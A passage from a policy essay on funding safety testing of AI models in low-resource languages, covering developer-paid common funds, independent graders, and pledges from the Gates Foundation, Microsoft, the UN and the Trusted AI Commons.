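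Developers have the strongest obligation to pay for testing their models, because they profit from the models and decide when to release them. The calculation above suggests that the largest developers could easily afford it. However, a company that hires its own graders can choose lenient ones or withhold bad results. Bhatia and colleagues raise a similar objection to schemes in which companies choose which researchers get access. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a national AI institute or a university could hire the graders and publish the results. The Forum considers such institutes well placed to bring together native speakers, though many countries with low-resource languages don't have one.

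Public and charitable money makes more sense for what every developer can use, such as text collections, translators' training and shared tests. Several large sums are on offer:

- The Gates Foundation committed $1 billion to "equitable AI" in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to help build and deliver equitable AI* (2026).
- Microsoft expects to invest $50 billion in AI for the Global South by the end of the decade. Multilingual and multicultural AI is one of five parts of the programme in *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* (2026), which also pays for infrastructure and training in schools.
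- António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called at the New Delhi summit for a global AI fund of $3 billion, as The Asia Group reports.

All of these cover far more than safety in particular languages. The Trusted AI Commons, another product of the summit, is more relevant. It would share tests, auditing tools and red-teaming methods, especially with countries that have few resources, and 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed it by February 2026, according to CPPR's *India AI Summit*. But its contributors are volunteers, and speakers of each language would still have to be paid to grade the answers to a shared test whenever a developer releases a new model.
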